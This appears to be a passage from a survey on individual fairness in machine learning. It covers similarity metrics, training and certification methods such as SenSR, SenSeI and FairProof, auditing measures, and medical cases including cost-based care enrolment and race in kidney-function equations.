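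Similar people can also be treated very differently even when few random pairs violate the condition, because most random pairs are far apart and could hardly violate it. Suppose the 1,000 applicants consist of 500 pairs of equals, with each applicant at distance 0 from their equal and distance 1 from everyone else. If the college admits one member of each pair and rejects the other, it violates the condition for only 500 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.1%, yet every applicant is treated as differently as possible from their equal. An auditor who uses this kind of guarantee should therefore also report the share of violations among close pairs.

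Rothblum and Yona use a similar construction to explain why they gave up the strict condition. They compare two metrics that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell apart. In one, everybody is at distance 1 from everybody else, so every rule satisfies the condition. In the other, each person has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 whose correct outcome is the opposite, so any strictly fair rule is wrong half the time. An algorithm that must never break the condition therefore has to allow for hidden counterparts even when there are none, and does hardly better than guessing.

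They admit that these metrics are contrived, and a real metric may be easier to work with. For the relaxed condition, their algorithms for linear and logistic models are efficient and work with any metric. The algorithms limit the average amount by which pairs exceed their distance, which is easier to optimise than the number of violating pairs. If the average excess is 0.0005, for example, at most 1% of pairs can exceed their distance by more than 0.05.

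### Fairness on average over many comparisons

Rothblum and Yona assume that the developer knows the distance between any two people. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, need only a random sample of pairs for which a panel of experts has estimated distances. Their method allows the metric to be too complicated to learn from the features in the data.

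The developer chooses a large collection of comparisons. Each comparison S is a set of pairs, such as all pairs of applicants with steady jobs in which one lives in the north of a city and the other in the south. For every S in the collection, the model must satisfy

average gap in treatment over S ≤ average distance over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance. The number of expert judgements needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles it. Each comparison must cover a reasonable share of the pairs that the experts might see.

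A few broad comparisons would give little protection. Kim and colleagues imagine a lender whose metric is an adjusted credit score, and two populations, P and Q, where P has better credit overall. If the lender only has to compare P with Q, the large average distance lets it treat everyone in P better than everyone in Q, including unqualified members of P and qualified members of Q. Adding a comparison between qualified members of P and qualified members of Q prevents this. Kim and colleagues therefore want the collection to include every set of pairs that a simple rule, such as a short decision tree, can pick out.

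Within a comparison, good treatment of some pairs can offset bad treatment of others. Suppose half the pairs in S are at distance 0.4 and half are at distance 0. A lender could treat the members of each pair at distance 0.4 identically and treat the members of each pair at distance 0 differently, with a gap of 0.4. The average gap in treatment and the average distance are both 0.2, so the lender complies unless another comparison separates the two kinds of pair.

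The guarantee is stronger for comparisons that contain only close pairs. If the average distance in S is 0.01 and τ is also 0.01, then for at least 90% of the pairs in S, the difference in predictions exceeds the pair's distance by no more than 0.2. This is a loose limit, and it doesn't apply to the other 10%. A few more judgements wouldn't extend the protection to every large set of pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that the number of judgements must grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is about the rate their method achieves, or the predictions become nearly useless.

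The method has an advantage when the party that builds the model can't be trusted. An advertising platform could take an advertiser's finished predictions and make the smallest changes that satisfy the comparisons, without seeing the data behind them. The guarantee then covers only the people whose predictions the platform has adjusted.

### Searching for the worst counterpart

Instead of waiting for an unfairly treated pair to turn up in the data, a developer can take one real person and construct the other. This is how Yurochkin and colleagues train models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness, or SenSR. Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SenSeI*, developed a version that stays closer to the Lipschitz condition. It repeats four steps:

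1. Take a batch of people from the training data.
2. For each person x, search for the counterpart x′ that makes D(h(x), h(x′)) − λd(x, x′) as large as possible. The number λ acts as a price on distance.
3. If the counterparts are further away on average than a set budget ε, raise λ. If they are closer, lower it.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its ordinary prediction error plus ρ times the average gap between people and their counterparts.

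Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant a chance of a loan equal to 0.5 + 0.1u + 0.2z, where u is income relative to the average and z is a neighbourhood rating from −1 to 1. The bank's metric, d, puts very little weight on neighbourhood. It sets the distance between two applicants at 0.1 times the difference in u plus 0.01 times the difference in z. An applicant with average income in the best neighbourhood has a chance of 0.7.

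Let λ be 2. Lowering the applicant's income by one unit would change the chance by 0.1, but the search would subtract 0.2 for the distance, so it does not change income. Moving the applicant to the worst neighbourhood changes the chance by 0.4, and the search subtracts only 0.04. The worst counterpart therefore has the same income, lives in the worst neighbourhood and has a chance of 0.3. The gap between the two chances is twice the model's weight on z. With ρ at 1, one step of size 0.02 on the penalty alone lowers this weight from 0.2 to 0.16 and the gap from 0.4 to 0.32.

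The correction depends completely on d. If the bank's metric had given neighbourhood a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.01, the same move would have covered a distance of 0.8, and the search would have found nothing to correct.

By contrast, SenSR looks for the counterpart for whom the model is most wrong, measured against the outcome recorded for the original person, and trains the model to predict the same outcome for the counterpart. Its fairness therefore depends on the accuracy of the records. If the bank's records wrongly list a reliable borrower as having defaulted, SenSR trains the model to predict default for similar people too. SenSeI penalises the gap between the model's outputs for the two people, regardless of the recorded outcomes, and the developer can trade accuracy against fairness by changing ρ.

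With either method, the counterpart does not have to come from the data. This lets a developer find unfairness towards people missing from the sample, though some of the search may be wasted on combinations of features that no real person has.

On the Adult income data, SenSR improved fairness but lowered balanced accuracy by four points. Removing the sensitive directions from the data before training barely lowered accuracy. But swapping "husband" and "wife" then left the prediction unchanged for only 86.8% of people, against 93.4% with SenSR, so SenSR's search did more than remove information from the data. Adversarial debiasing, a method designed for group fairness, more than halved the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates. But its predictions survived the husband-and-wife swap for only 80.7% of people, fewer than under ordinary training. Yurochkin and Sun report that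 SenSeI improved on several recent methods in predicting incomes and occupations and in detecting toxic comments.

SenSeI's formal guarantee again applies to an average. If moving people by an average distance of ε can never produce an average gap larger than 0.02, then at most 20% of people have a counterpart within ε whom the model treats at least 0.1 differently. The requirement is stricter than the Lipschitz condition in one respect, because it limits only the average distance and so lets the search move some people much farther than ε. With ε = 0.05, for example, the search can move one person in ten by 0.5 and leave the rest where they are.

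Yurochkin and colleagues also analyzed how errors in the metric affect SenSR's fairness guarantee. More training data reduces the uncertainty due to the limited sample, but not the uncertainty due to errors in the metric, which doubles if the developer cuts the search budget to a quarter of its original size.

### Proving that no violation exists

A search for an unfair counterpart may miss one that exists, so certification aims to prove that there is none. The basic idea is to calculate the range of outputs for a whole region of inputs at once. Suppose a model scores job applicants by adding 0.05 for each year of experience and 0.005 for each point on a test. Everyone with 4 to 6 years of experience and 60 to 70 points must score between 0.50 and 0.65, so the scores of any two such applicants, real or hypothetical, differ by at most 0.15.

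Neural networks make this much harder. Many methods overestimate the range a little at each layer, so they may fail to certify a fair network. Exact methods can be very slow. *FairProof* (2024) notes that the obvious way to calculate how far a person is from the nearest change of decision takes time exponential in the number of hidden neurons.

*FairProof* produces a certificate for one person at a time. It sets the person's sensitive feature to each possible value, finds how far the other features can move before the decision changes, and takes the smallest of these distances. Suppose a bank lends to men who earn at least $40,000 and to women who earn at least $45,000. A man who earns $50,000 is $10,000 above the minimum for men and $5,000 above the minimum for women, so his certificate is $5,000. Anyone whose income is within $5,000 of his gets the same decision, regardless of sex. A man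 who earns $43,000 would lose the loan if he were a woman, so he gets no certificate.

Local certificates like this one cover inputs close to a given person's. *CertiFair* (2022) aims to cover all similar pairs of people by joining two copies of a network into one that takes a pair as input. In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) divide the possible inputs into regions and try to return either a certificate or a counterexample for each. They tested the method on 25 real neural networks. *FairQuant* (2024) gives a yes-or-no answer and also quantifies how fair a network is.

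A global certificate for yes-or-no decisions would require the same decision for everyone in the line of 101 applicants, because each applicant is similar to the next. Global certificates are therefore more useful when they limit the gap between scores, or when "similar" means identical except for a protected attribute.

More recently, *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) extends verification to models that combine many decision trees. Under its definition of fairness, changing someone's sex, race or age, along with small changes in their other features, must not alter the decision. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) notes that verification doesn't make an unfair model fairer, so it builds the guarantee into training.

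Most of these methods use a metric under which sensitive features should have no influence on the decision. Fleisher's Affirmative Action university would fail certification under that metric because it adds points to black applicants' scores. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (2022) is more flexible because it gives worst-case guarantees under several metrics, including ones learned from data.

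### Finding the metric that fits a model

Yeom and Fredrikson start with a finished model rather than a metric. They then look for a minimal metric, one that makes the model individually fair without making distances larger than necessary.

This is easiest for a linear model. Suppose a lender's model raises the chance of a loan by 0.02 for each extra $10,000 of income and lowers it by 0.06 for people from a certain district. Among metrics that add up weighted differences between applicants' features, the smallest one that makes this model fair has weights of 0.02 per $10,000 of income and 0.06 for the district. If either weight were smaller, the model would fail the fairness condition for two people who differ only in that feature. Under this smallest metric, living in the district matters as much as a $30,000 difference in income.

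Every model is fair under some metric, so finding one doesn't show that the model is fair. But it lets a regulator judge the metric without having to design one. Many people who couldn't state the right distance between two applicants could decide whether an address should count as much as $30,000.

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature. Yeom and Fredrikson make such models fair under a chosen metric by randomised smoothing, which averages a model's output over many randomly altered copies of the input. The technique comes from work on adversarial attacks. Suppose a model passes everyone who scores at least 50, so that two people with scores of 49.5 and 50.5 get opposite results. If the developer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each score and averages the results, their chances of passing become about 0.48 and 0.52. In their experiments, Yeom and Fredrikson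 applied the minimal metrics of linear models to neural networks in this way. This gave meaningful guarantees and reduced the models' usefulness only slightly.

### What auditors measure

An auditor with a metric and a model must still choose how to summarise thousands of pairs. The summary closest to the Lipschitz condition is the largest ratio of outcome distance to metric distance, but, as Olson and colleagues pointed out, it is unstable for very close pairs. If two people are 0.001 apart and their chances differ by 0.02, the ratio is 20. Correcting their distance to 0.002 cuts it to 10. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* uses the 99th percentile of the ratios because it is more stable. With 1,000 people, however, this measure leaves out the worst 4,995 pairs, so it can completely miss bad treatment of five people.

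In 2021, Subha Maity and colleagues proposed a statistical test that also uses Olson and colleagues' other measure, the ratio of a model's error after small unfavourable moves to its error before them. The auditor checks, at a stated level of confidence, whether the average ratio exceeds a set limit by more than sampling error could explain.

But the ratio measures how differently the model treats people only indirectly. With the usual logarithmic loss, a drop of ten percentage points in the predicted chance of the correct outcome multiplies the loss by 2.1 if the drop is from 0.9 to 0.8, but by only 1.3 if it is from 0.5 to 0.4.

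Consistency scores avoid the choice of a scale for d by comparing each person with their k nearest neighbours:

consistency = 1 − average of |h(x) − mean prediction for x's neighbours|.

A model that gives everyone the same prediction as their neighbours has a consistency score of 1. A much worse model can also score 1, because consistency compares each person's prediction with the mean of their neighbours' predictions. For example, a person with a prediction of 0.5 counts as perfectly consistent with four neighbours at 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, whose mean is 0.5. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* reports that Waller and colleagues criticised consistency in 2025 for this kind of averaging and for its sensitivity to the underlying metric, but uses the score because it is simple.

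Small changes in people's features can change who a person's nearest neighbours are. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* studies the case where everyone's features change slightly but the model's predictions stay the same. If nobody moves by more than ε, the distance between two people changes by at most 2ε. A neighbour can therefore move 2ε further away while an outsider comes 2ε closer, so a person is sure to keep the same neighbours only if the gap between the furthest neighbour and the nearest outsider is more than 4ε. For example, if the tenth neighbour is 0.30 away and the next person is 0.35 away, the ten neighbours stay the same when everyone moves by less than 0.0125.

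Replacing one of ten neighbours can change an average score by up to 0.1, but it can change a score based on the worst-treated neighbour by up to 1. In tests on three data sets, the worst-neighbour score was the least stable, and the median and trimmed mean were the most stable. The median and trimmed mean are stable because they give little or no weight to extreme cases, but a person with a serious complaint is likely to be an extreme case.

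Another common test changes a person's recorded sex, race or age and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The husband-and-wife figures for SenSR come from a test of this kind. Djiberou Mahamadou, Goetz and Altman applied it to 1,000 German credit records in *Individual Fairness Through Reweighting and Tuning* (2024). For some attributes, ordinary logistic regression did as well as two models trained to be fair, so a high score doesn't show that fairness training had any effect. A model can also pass while relying on an address or job title that reveals the protected attribute.

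Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues propose counting similar pairs whose recorded outcomes differ but whose predictions agree, then subtracting the same count for a model without fairness training. The two fair models gained little on this measure. It counts agreement as a gain even if the recorded difference was justified, so it also depends on the metric having picked out pairs that deserve the same outcome.

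### Evidence that an individual can use

Knowing that a lender's average consistency is 0.92 is of little use to an applicant. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence. The Lipschitz condition meets this requirement because two people and their chances are enough to prove a violation. The averages that Kim and colleagues use can also lead to such evidence. If the average gap in a comparison exceeds the average distance by more than τ, the gap for at least one pair must exceed that pair's distance by more than τ, and an auditor can look for that pair.

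Ben-David and colleagues also want measures of unfairness to account for who is treated worse, for example by using an order on the possible decisions. In the earlier example of 1,000 nearly identical applicants, if five have a 10% chance of admission and the others 80%, five people have a complaint. If the chances are swapped, the other 995 do. The number of violating pairs and the size of every gap are the same in both cases, so every measure based only on distances gives the same result.

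If each violation identifies which person was treated worse, an auditor can add up the harm to members of different groups and still keep the evidence for each person. The auditor may find, for example, that most of the people treated worse are women, even if men and women appear in equally many violating pairs.

### Changing the metric and nothing else

The most direct way to find out how much a metric matters is to change only the metric. Yurochkin and colleagues did this with a model that classifies words as positive or negative. Since a person's name should not affect the result, they put all names close together. One version of the metric used patterns learned from about 11,000 baby names, and the other, which they call expert knowledge, used the 94 names in the test itself. The table gives each model's accuracy and the differences in its average scores between two groups of names and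 between two sentences about going to get Italian or Mexican food.

| Measure | Ordinary training | SenSR, baby names | SenSR, test names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 94% | 93% |
| Gap between white and African-American names | 7.01 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Gap between male and female names | 5.59 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Gap between Italian and Mexican food | 4.10 | 0.23 | 1.11 |

The metric built from the test names looks better when tested on names, but on food, which neither metric was designed for, it leaves a gap almost five times as large as the other metric does. An auditor who tested only on names would have chosen the metric that generalised worse. Yurochkin and colleagues describe this as overfitting to fairness.

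Even with the same features and weights, a model can pass or fail depending on the scale or tolerance. In *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, Ding, Song and colleagues (2026) studied models that make several predictions at once, such as a patient's risk of death and length of stay. Their measure compares predictions across tasks as well as people, so it differs slightly from the Lipschitz condition, but both have the same problem. Some audits derive the permitted gap from distances inside the model being tested. On one set of hospital data, four models produced average tolerances from 0.275 to 0.416, so a gap of 0.35 would be a violation for one model and acceptable for another.

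When Ding and colleagues gave all seven models the same tolerance on a second set of hospital data, one model rose from last place to first. The new scores were close together, and each came from only three runs, so this ranking isn't very reliable either. But a developer clearly shouldn't be able to improve a model's fairness score by loosening the tolerance.

Some changes of metric are hard to test. *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) studies hiring and fraud detection. An employer learns how well people do the job only if it hires them, and a bank rarely learns whether a transaction was fraudulent unless it checks. So an auditor who replaces a metric based on applicants' qualifications with one based on job performance has to drop the rejected applicants, who are the most likely to complain, from the audit.

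### Checking how far a verdict depends on the metric

The lending example with three equally accurate predictors shows how an auditor could check a verdict. One metric compares borrowers by whether they have a job, another by whether they have savings, and a third by both. Suppose a new model gives loans with probability 0.80 to people with both a job and savings, 0.55 to those with only a job, 0.45 to those with only savings, and 0.20 to those with neither.

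| Pair of borrowers | Gap in treatment | Distance: jobs only | Distance: savings only | Distance: both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with only a job, one with only savings | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| One with only a job, one with both | 0.25 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| One with only a job, one with neither | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.40 |

Each of these pairs fails the condition under only one metric and passes under the other two. So although the model violates the condition under all three metrics and may seem safe to call unfair, the auditor can't tell any of these borrowers that they have been wronged without first defending a particular metric.

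A procedure that would bring this out has six steps:

1. Before looking at any results, collect the metrics that informed people would defend, including different weights and different corrections for disadvantage. Write down the reason for each, and leave out any that nobody would defend in public.
2. Fix the model, the people, the outcome distance and the tolerance. Test every metric on the same pairs, and include pairs that are close under at least one metric, since random pairs will mostly be too far apart to matter.
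3. For each metric, list the pairs that violate the condition, with the size of the excess and the person who gets the worse treatment. Use a worst-case search to look for violations outside the data, and certify the regions where that is feasible.
4. Multiply all the distances by factors such as 0.5, 0.8, 1.25 and 2. Under the metric with both features, the pair in the table's last row passes with a gap of 0.35 and a distance of 0.40, but would fail if the distances were 20% smaller.
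5. Change people's recorded features by amounts that could be measurement error, and repeat the test. A violation that disappears may say more about the records than about the model.
6. Separate the pairs that fail under every metric from those that fail under only some.

A pair that fails under every defensible metric, at every plausible scale, is strong evidence against the model. When a pair fails under only some metrics, the auditor should report which ones and what judgement distinguishes them from the others. In the table, that judgement is whether savings should count. The model's own minimal metric can make the disagreement more concrete, because it shows how much weight the lender has given to savings in practice.

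The lender should repeat the audit after the model has been in use for a while. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, point out that when similar people must get similar decisions, applicants have a reason to imitate those who were accepted. If enough applicants move money into a savings account for the week of their application, savings will no longer distinguish borrowers as well as they did, and a metric that relies on them will treat dissimilar borrowers as similar.

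## Choosing a metric for medical decisions

Doctors had long compared new patients with similar past ones, so medicine seemed a good place to find a ready-made metric for individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues suggested AALIM, a cardiology research project, as a possible starting point, but admitted that it did not yet provide the metric they needed. AALIM aimed to help physicians make a diagnosis by retrieving other physicians' opinions on similar patients. It judged similarity using ultrasound videos of the heart, heart sounds, electrocardiograms and physicians' reports.

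Dwork and colleagues were thinking of insurance rather than diagnosis. In 2010, life insurers were testing whether records of people's food purchases and exercise habits could replace some blood and urine tests. The researchers hoped a metric extracted from AALIM would ensure that people with similar medical conditions got similar policies.

Fleisher replied that a metric built for diagnosis will usually lack the moral judgements that fairness needs, and the insurance case supports him. Suppose two applicants have equally narrowed arteries, but one inherited high cholesterol and the other smoked for thirty years. Their medical similarity doesn't settle whether an insurer may charge the smoker more. A cardiologist would consider a patient with heart failure and one with lung disease very different, yet the two may have an equal claim to home visits from a nurse.

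His objection is weaker when the decision is about diagnosis. If software advises which patients should have an ultrasound scan, people with the same signs and symptoms should usually get the same advice. Even then, the retrieved opinions may share a bias. If past physicians often attributed women's chest pain to anxiety, a system that retrieves their opinions will suggest anxiety for the next woman with chest pain.

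### Five meanings of "similar patients"

Two patients can have similar symptoms but respond differently to the same treatment. At least five kinds of similarity matter in medicine, and they suit different decisions.

| Kind of similarity | What the two patients share | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Complaints, signs and test results | Which diagnoses to consider, which tests to order |
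| Risk | The chance of harm if nobody intervenes | Alerts, screening, monitoring |
| Need | How ill they are and how much care they require | Nursing time, places in care programmes |
| Expected benefit | How much a treatment would improve their outcome | Choice of treatment, scarce drugs and organs |
| Prognosis | The likely course of the illness under a given plan | Advice to patients, planning of later care |

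Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine*, use an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to illustrate the second kind. Individual fairness there means that similar patients get similar predicted chances of developing sepsis. Risk suits an alert because its purpose is to bring a nurse to the bedside before the harm occurs. It suits the choice of a drug less well, as three invented patients show:

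| Patient | Risk of death without the drug | Risk of death with the drug | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Q | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| R | 25% | 5% | 20 points |

If d is the difference in risk without the drug, P and Q are at distance 0, and a hospital must offer them the drug with the same probability. If d is the difference in benefit, P and R are at distance 0 instead, and P and Q are 0.18 apart. With total variation as the outcome distance, a hospital that wants to treat P and spare Q the side effects needs them to be at distance 1, so 0.18 is too small. The hospital has to rescale the distances as well as choose what they measure.

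Expected benefit is often the fairest basis for allocating a treatment, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. It may also conflict with need. A patient too ill for the treatment to help has the greatest need and almost no expected benefit, and doctors who rank such a patient last are making a moral choice.

In *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, Joakimsen, Lund and colleagues (2026) built a working similarity metric for prognosis from 42,917 back operations in Norway. For each new patient, their program finds the 50 most similar past patients and reports how much pain and disability each had a year after surgery. It measures similarity by adding up the differences in 22 features, giving more weight to those that contribute more to a model's predictions of disability. Sex must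 match, age must be within five years, and disability before the operation must be within five points on a 100-point scale. Experienced surgeons and a lawyer reviewed the features.

This seems a sensible way to show patients what happened to people like them, but it would make a poor fairness metric. The program never compares a woman with a man because sex must match, so an auditor who used it could not discover that a hospital was refusing surgery to women. The registry also covers only people who had surgery, so it can't show how much the surgery helped them.

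Researchers who build prediction models from similar patients also choose the metric in advance. *A Personalized Predictive Model That Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2025) recommends that specialists in the disease pick the features, or that developers take them from the medical literature. But picking features for accurate prediction does not settle which differences between patients should affect their care.

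### Three patients and a care programme

Suppose a hospital runs a programme of extra care for people with complex illnesses. It enrols patients at random, with probabilities that depend on how much a model predicts their care will cost next year.

| Patient | Predicted cost | Chronic conditions | Chance of enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | $8,000 | 5 | 0.3 |
| C | $12,000 | 5 | 0.7 |

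An auditor could define d as the difference in predicted cost divided by $10,000, or as the difference in the number of chronic conditions divided by 5.

| Pair | Gap in treatment | Distance by cost | Distance by conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

Every pair passes under the cost metric, but B and C fail under the conditions metric because they are equally ill and C is more than twice as likely to get a place. The hospital could fix this without adding places by giving A a chance of 0.3 and B and C 0.5 each, which keeps the expected number of enrolments at 1.3. That rule would fail the cost metric, since A and B would no longer get the same chance. To satisfy both metrics, the hospital would have to treat A like B and B like C, which means giving all three the same chance.

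Cost would be a reasonable basis for setting a budget. But if the programme exists to help people who are ill, B has a strong complaint. B may cost less than C only because B lives far from a clinic or can't take time off work.

This happened on a large scale in the United States. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial cost-prediction model that hospitals used to choose patients for such programmes. The hospital in the study automatically considered patients for enrolment if they scored above a cutoff. At that cutoff, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos,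 Van Calster et al., 2026) traces the bias to the use of cost as a stand-in for need, which ignored unequal access to care.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* summarises the result as a cut of more than half in the number of Black patients eligible for that help.

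Their main comparison was between people with the same score but different levels of illness, like A and B. Equal treatment always satisfies the Lipschitz condition, so the condition can't detect that problem under either metric. Eva's inverse condition would detect it. But the same bias also produces pairs like B and C, who are equally ill but have different scores, and these pairs violate the Lipschitz condition if the metric measures illness.

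The number of recorded conditions is still an imperfect measure of need. Five mild conditions may require less care than one severe one, and people who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses. If B really had seven conditions, the metric would put B at distance 0 from C even though B needed more help. Replacing cost with diagnoses therefore reduces the effect of unequal access but doesn't remove it.

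### Race and kidney function

The dispute over the care programme is about which quantity the similarity metric should use. Doctors may agree on the quantity but disagree about how to measure it, as they did over using race to estimate kidney function.

Doctors usually estimate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle. In the United States, an adult can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimated rate falls to 20 millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size, or when dialysis begins. An equation that the research group CKD-EPI published in 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black, and an older equation multiplied it by about 1.21. The equations included this adjustment because Black participants in the underlying studies had, on average, more creatinine in their blood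 than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

Consider two men aged 60, one White and one Black, who both have a creatinine level of 3.5 milligrams per decilitre. The 2009 equation gives the White man an estimate of 17.9 and the Black man 20.8, so only the White man can start waiting. If both men's kidney function fell by 3 units a year, the Black man would reach the threshold about 13 months after a White man with the same creatinine level. (The threshold is also a sharp cut-off, which would cause trouble for the Lipschitz condition under any gradual metric.)

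A metric based on creatinine, age and sex puts the two men at distance 0, so the delay is unfair. A metric based on the 2009 estimate puts them 2.9 units apart, so the delay follows from a real difference in health. Both sides could accept that kidney function should count, but they disagreed about whether a person's race is good enough evidence of it. Critics pointed out that race is a social category, that a group average may be wrong for a particular patient, and that the multiplier treated everyone recorded as Black the same, including people of mixed ancestry.

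In 2021 CKD-EPI published an equation without race, and a task force of two US kidney organisations recommended it. It gives both men an estimate of 19.2, so both qualify. But this didn't simply replace a wrong measurement with a right one. Inker and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, compared the estimates with direct measurements of kidney function:

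| Equation | Typical error for Black participants | Typical error for other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2009 equation's errors differed between the groups by 3.2 units, and the 2021 equation's errors differ by 7.5. These figures cover people with all levels of kidney function, so the gap near the transplant threshold may be smaller. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the switch to the 2021 equation. The 2009 equation tended to make Black patients look healthier than they were, which could delay a transplant. The 2021 equation tends to make them look sicker, which gives them earlier access to the waiting list. The same error can do harm in other decisions, for example if it leads a doctor to prescribe too low a dose of a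 drug or to turn down a healthy person who wants to donate a kidney. A metric that is acceptable for the waiting list may therefore need checking before a hospital uses it for prescriptions.

Better measurement can make the choice easier. Inker and colleagues found that equations without race were more accurate, and had smaller differences between the groups, when they used both creatinine and another blood marker, cystatin C, rather than only one of them. Using both markers seems preferable to either side's position in the original dispute, because it relies more on information about the patient and less on the patient's group.

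The network that runs organ transplants in the United States also tried to correct past decisions. It banned race-based estimates in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to find Black candidates who would have qualified earlier under a race-neutral estimate and apply to adjust their waiting time. By March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had gained about two years of waiting time on average, according to the Associated Press. Changing the equation alone would have treated new patients alike but left Black candidates already on the list behind others with the same medical history.

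Leaving out a protected attribute can also make a medical metric worse. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MELD, a score that determines priority for liver transplants. MELD applied the same creatinine standard to both sexes, although women typically have lower levels. It therefore underestimated kidney problems in women and reduced their chances of a transplant.

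A woman with a creatinine level of 1.18 has the same kidney function as a man of her age with 1.5, according to the 2021 kidney equation. The original MELD formula gives her about 2.3 points fewer than him if their other results are the same. This gap is fair under a metric based on the raw readings, but not under one based on kidney function. Since 2023 the US system has used a revised score that, among other changes, adds 1.33 points for women.

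A similar problem affects pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Xu, Xiao and colleagues report that these devices missed low oxygen levels about three times as often in Black people, because darker skin responds differently to the light. Two patients with the same reading may therefore differ in how much oxygen they need. A hospital could correct the readings for skin tone, but a device that works equally well on everyone would be a sounder basis for the metric.

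### How much evidence medicine has

Medical applications of individual fairness are sparse, according to Anderson and Visweswaran (2025). For *Algorithmic individual fairness and healthcare*, they searched four databases for work published since 2013. They found 2,498 records and ended up with 32 articles, including seven that they added by hand. These articles include general technical work as well as medical applications. Ten of the 32 defined similarity through counterfactuals, and six learned a distance from data.

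Liu and colleagues reviewed 467 papers on fairness in clinical AI. Of these, 435 used group fairness and 20 used individual fairness. Eight of the 20 compared similar patients and seven used counterfactuals. All 467 relied on data about past patients, so none tested a fairness measure while doctors were using a model to treat people. Clinicians are best placed to answer questions about which patients are alike, such as triplet queries, but they took part in only 33 of the papers, most often to evaluate a model's outputs.

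Matos and colleagues identified 63 fairness measures that researchers could use for clinical prediction, two of which measured individual fairness. They left out measures that need counterfactual predictions, which partly explains the low number. An earlier version of the review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), gives another reason: turning individual fairness into a measurement is hard and sometimes controversial. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a systematic review from June 2026, found that every study it included assessed group fairness, probably because group measures are better established, easier to interpret and closer to what regulators ask for.

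Xu, Xiao and colleagues also say that the difficulty of defining a similarity metric often limits the use of individual fairness in medicine. Hospitals already compare patients using scores such as MELD and estimates of kidney function, but they mostly lack an argument that a particular score measures what should count for a particular decision.

### Comparing patients in hospital records

In the largest hospital study described here, *Integrating Group and Individual Fairness Auditing in Clinical AI*, Xu, Hwang and colleagues (2025) developed an auditing tool called EquiLense and tested it on the records of 59,047 patients aged 50 or over who had surgery between 2012 and 2022. They trained one model to predict delirium, a state of sudden confusion that followed about 15% of operations, and another to predict readmission within 30 days. They built both models to demonstrate the tool, not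 for use in hospitals.

EquiLense represents each patient as a list of clinical features, such as age, body mass index, other illnesses, pain, type of anaesthesia and type of surgery, but leaves out race, sex and insurance. It treats two patients as similar if the cosine distance between their lists is at most 0.01. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. For each White patient, the tool finds all similar patients and averages the absolute differences between that patient's predicted probability and theirs, separately for each racial or ethnic group.

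For delirium, the average gap in predicted risk was 0.074 between similar White patients and 0.119 between White patients and similar Asian patients. The first figure is a baseline for how much predictions differ when race can't be the reason. The extra 0.045 suggests something connected with race affects the predictions. However, the tool averages absolute gaps, so these figures don't show whether the model gave Asian patients higher or lower risks. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to watch more closely, the direction of the gap determines which patients have reason to complain.

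When Xu, Hwang and colleagues removed race and ethnicity from the model, the gaps shrank for most pairs of groups and accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.83. The exception was the gap between Black and Native American patients, but the test data included only 32 Native Americans. Some improvement was almost certain because the metric ignores race, so any effect of race on the predictions adds to the gaps. Whether removing race made the model fairer depends on whether it had helped correct for something the clinical features measured badly.

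In a separate test of individual fairness, the gaps were consistently smaller when the researchers used the full set of clinical features than when they used only age, body mass index and a score for other illnesses. One would expect this if the short list matches people who differ in relevant ways. For example, a patient having a heart bypass and one having a hernia repair can be the same age and otherwise equally healthy, but the bypass patient may well have a higher risk of delirium.

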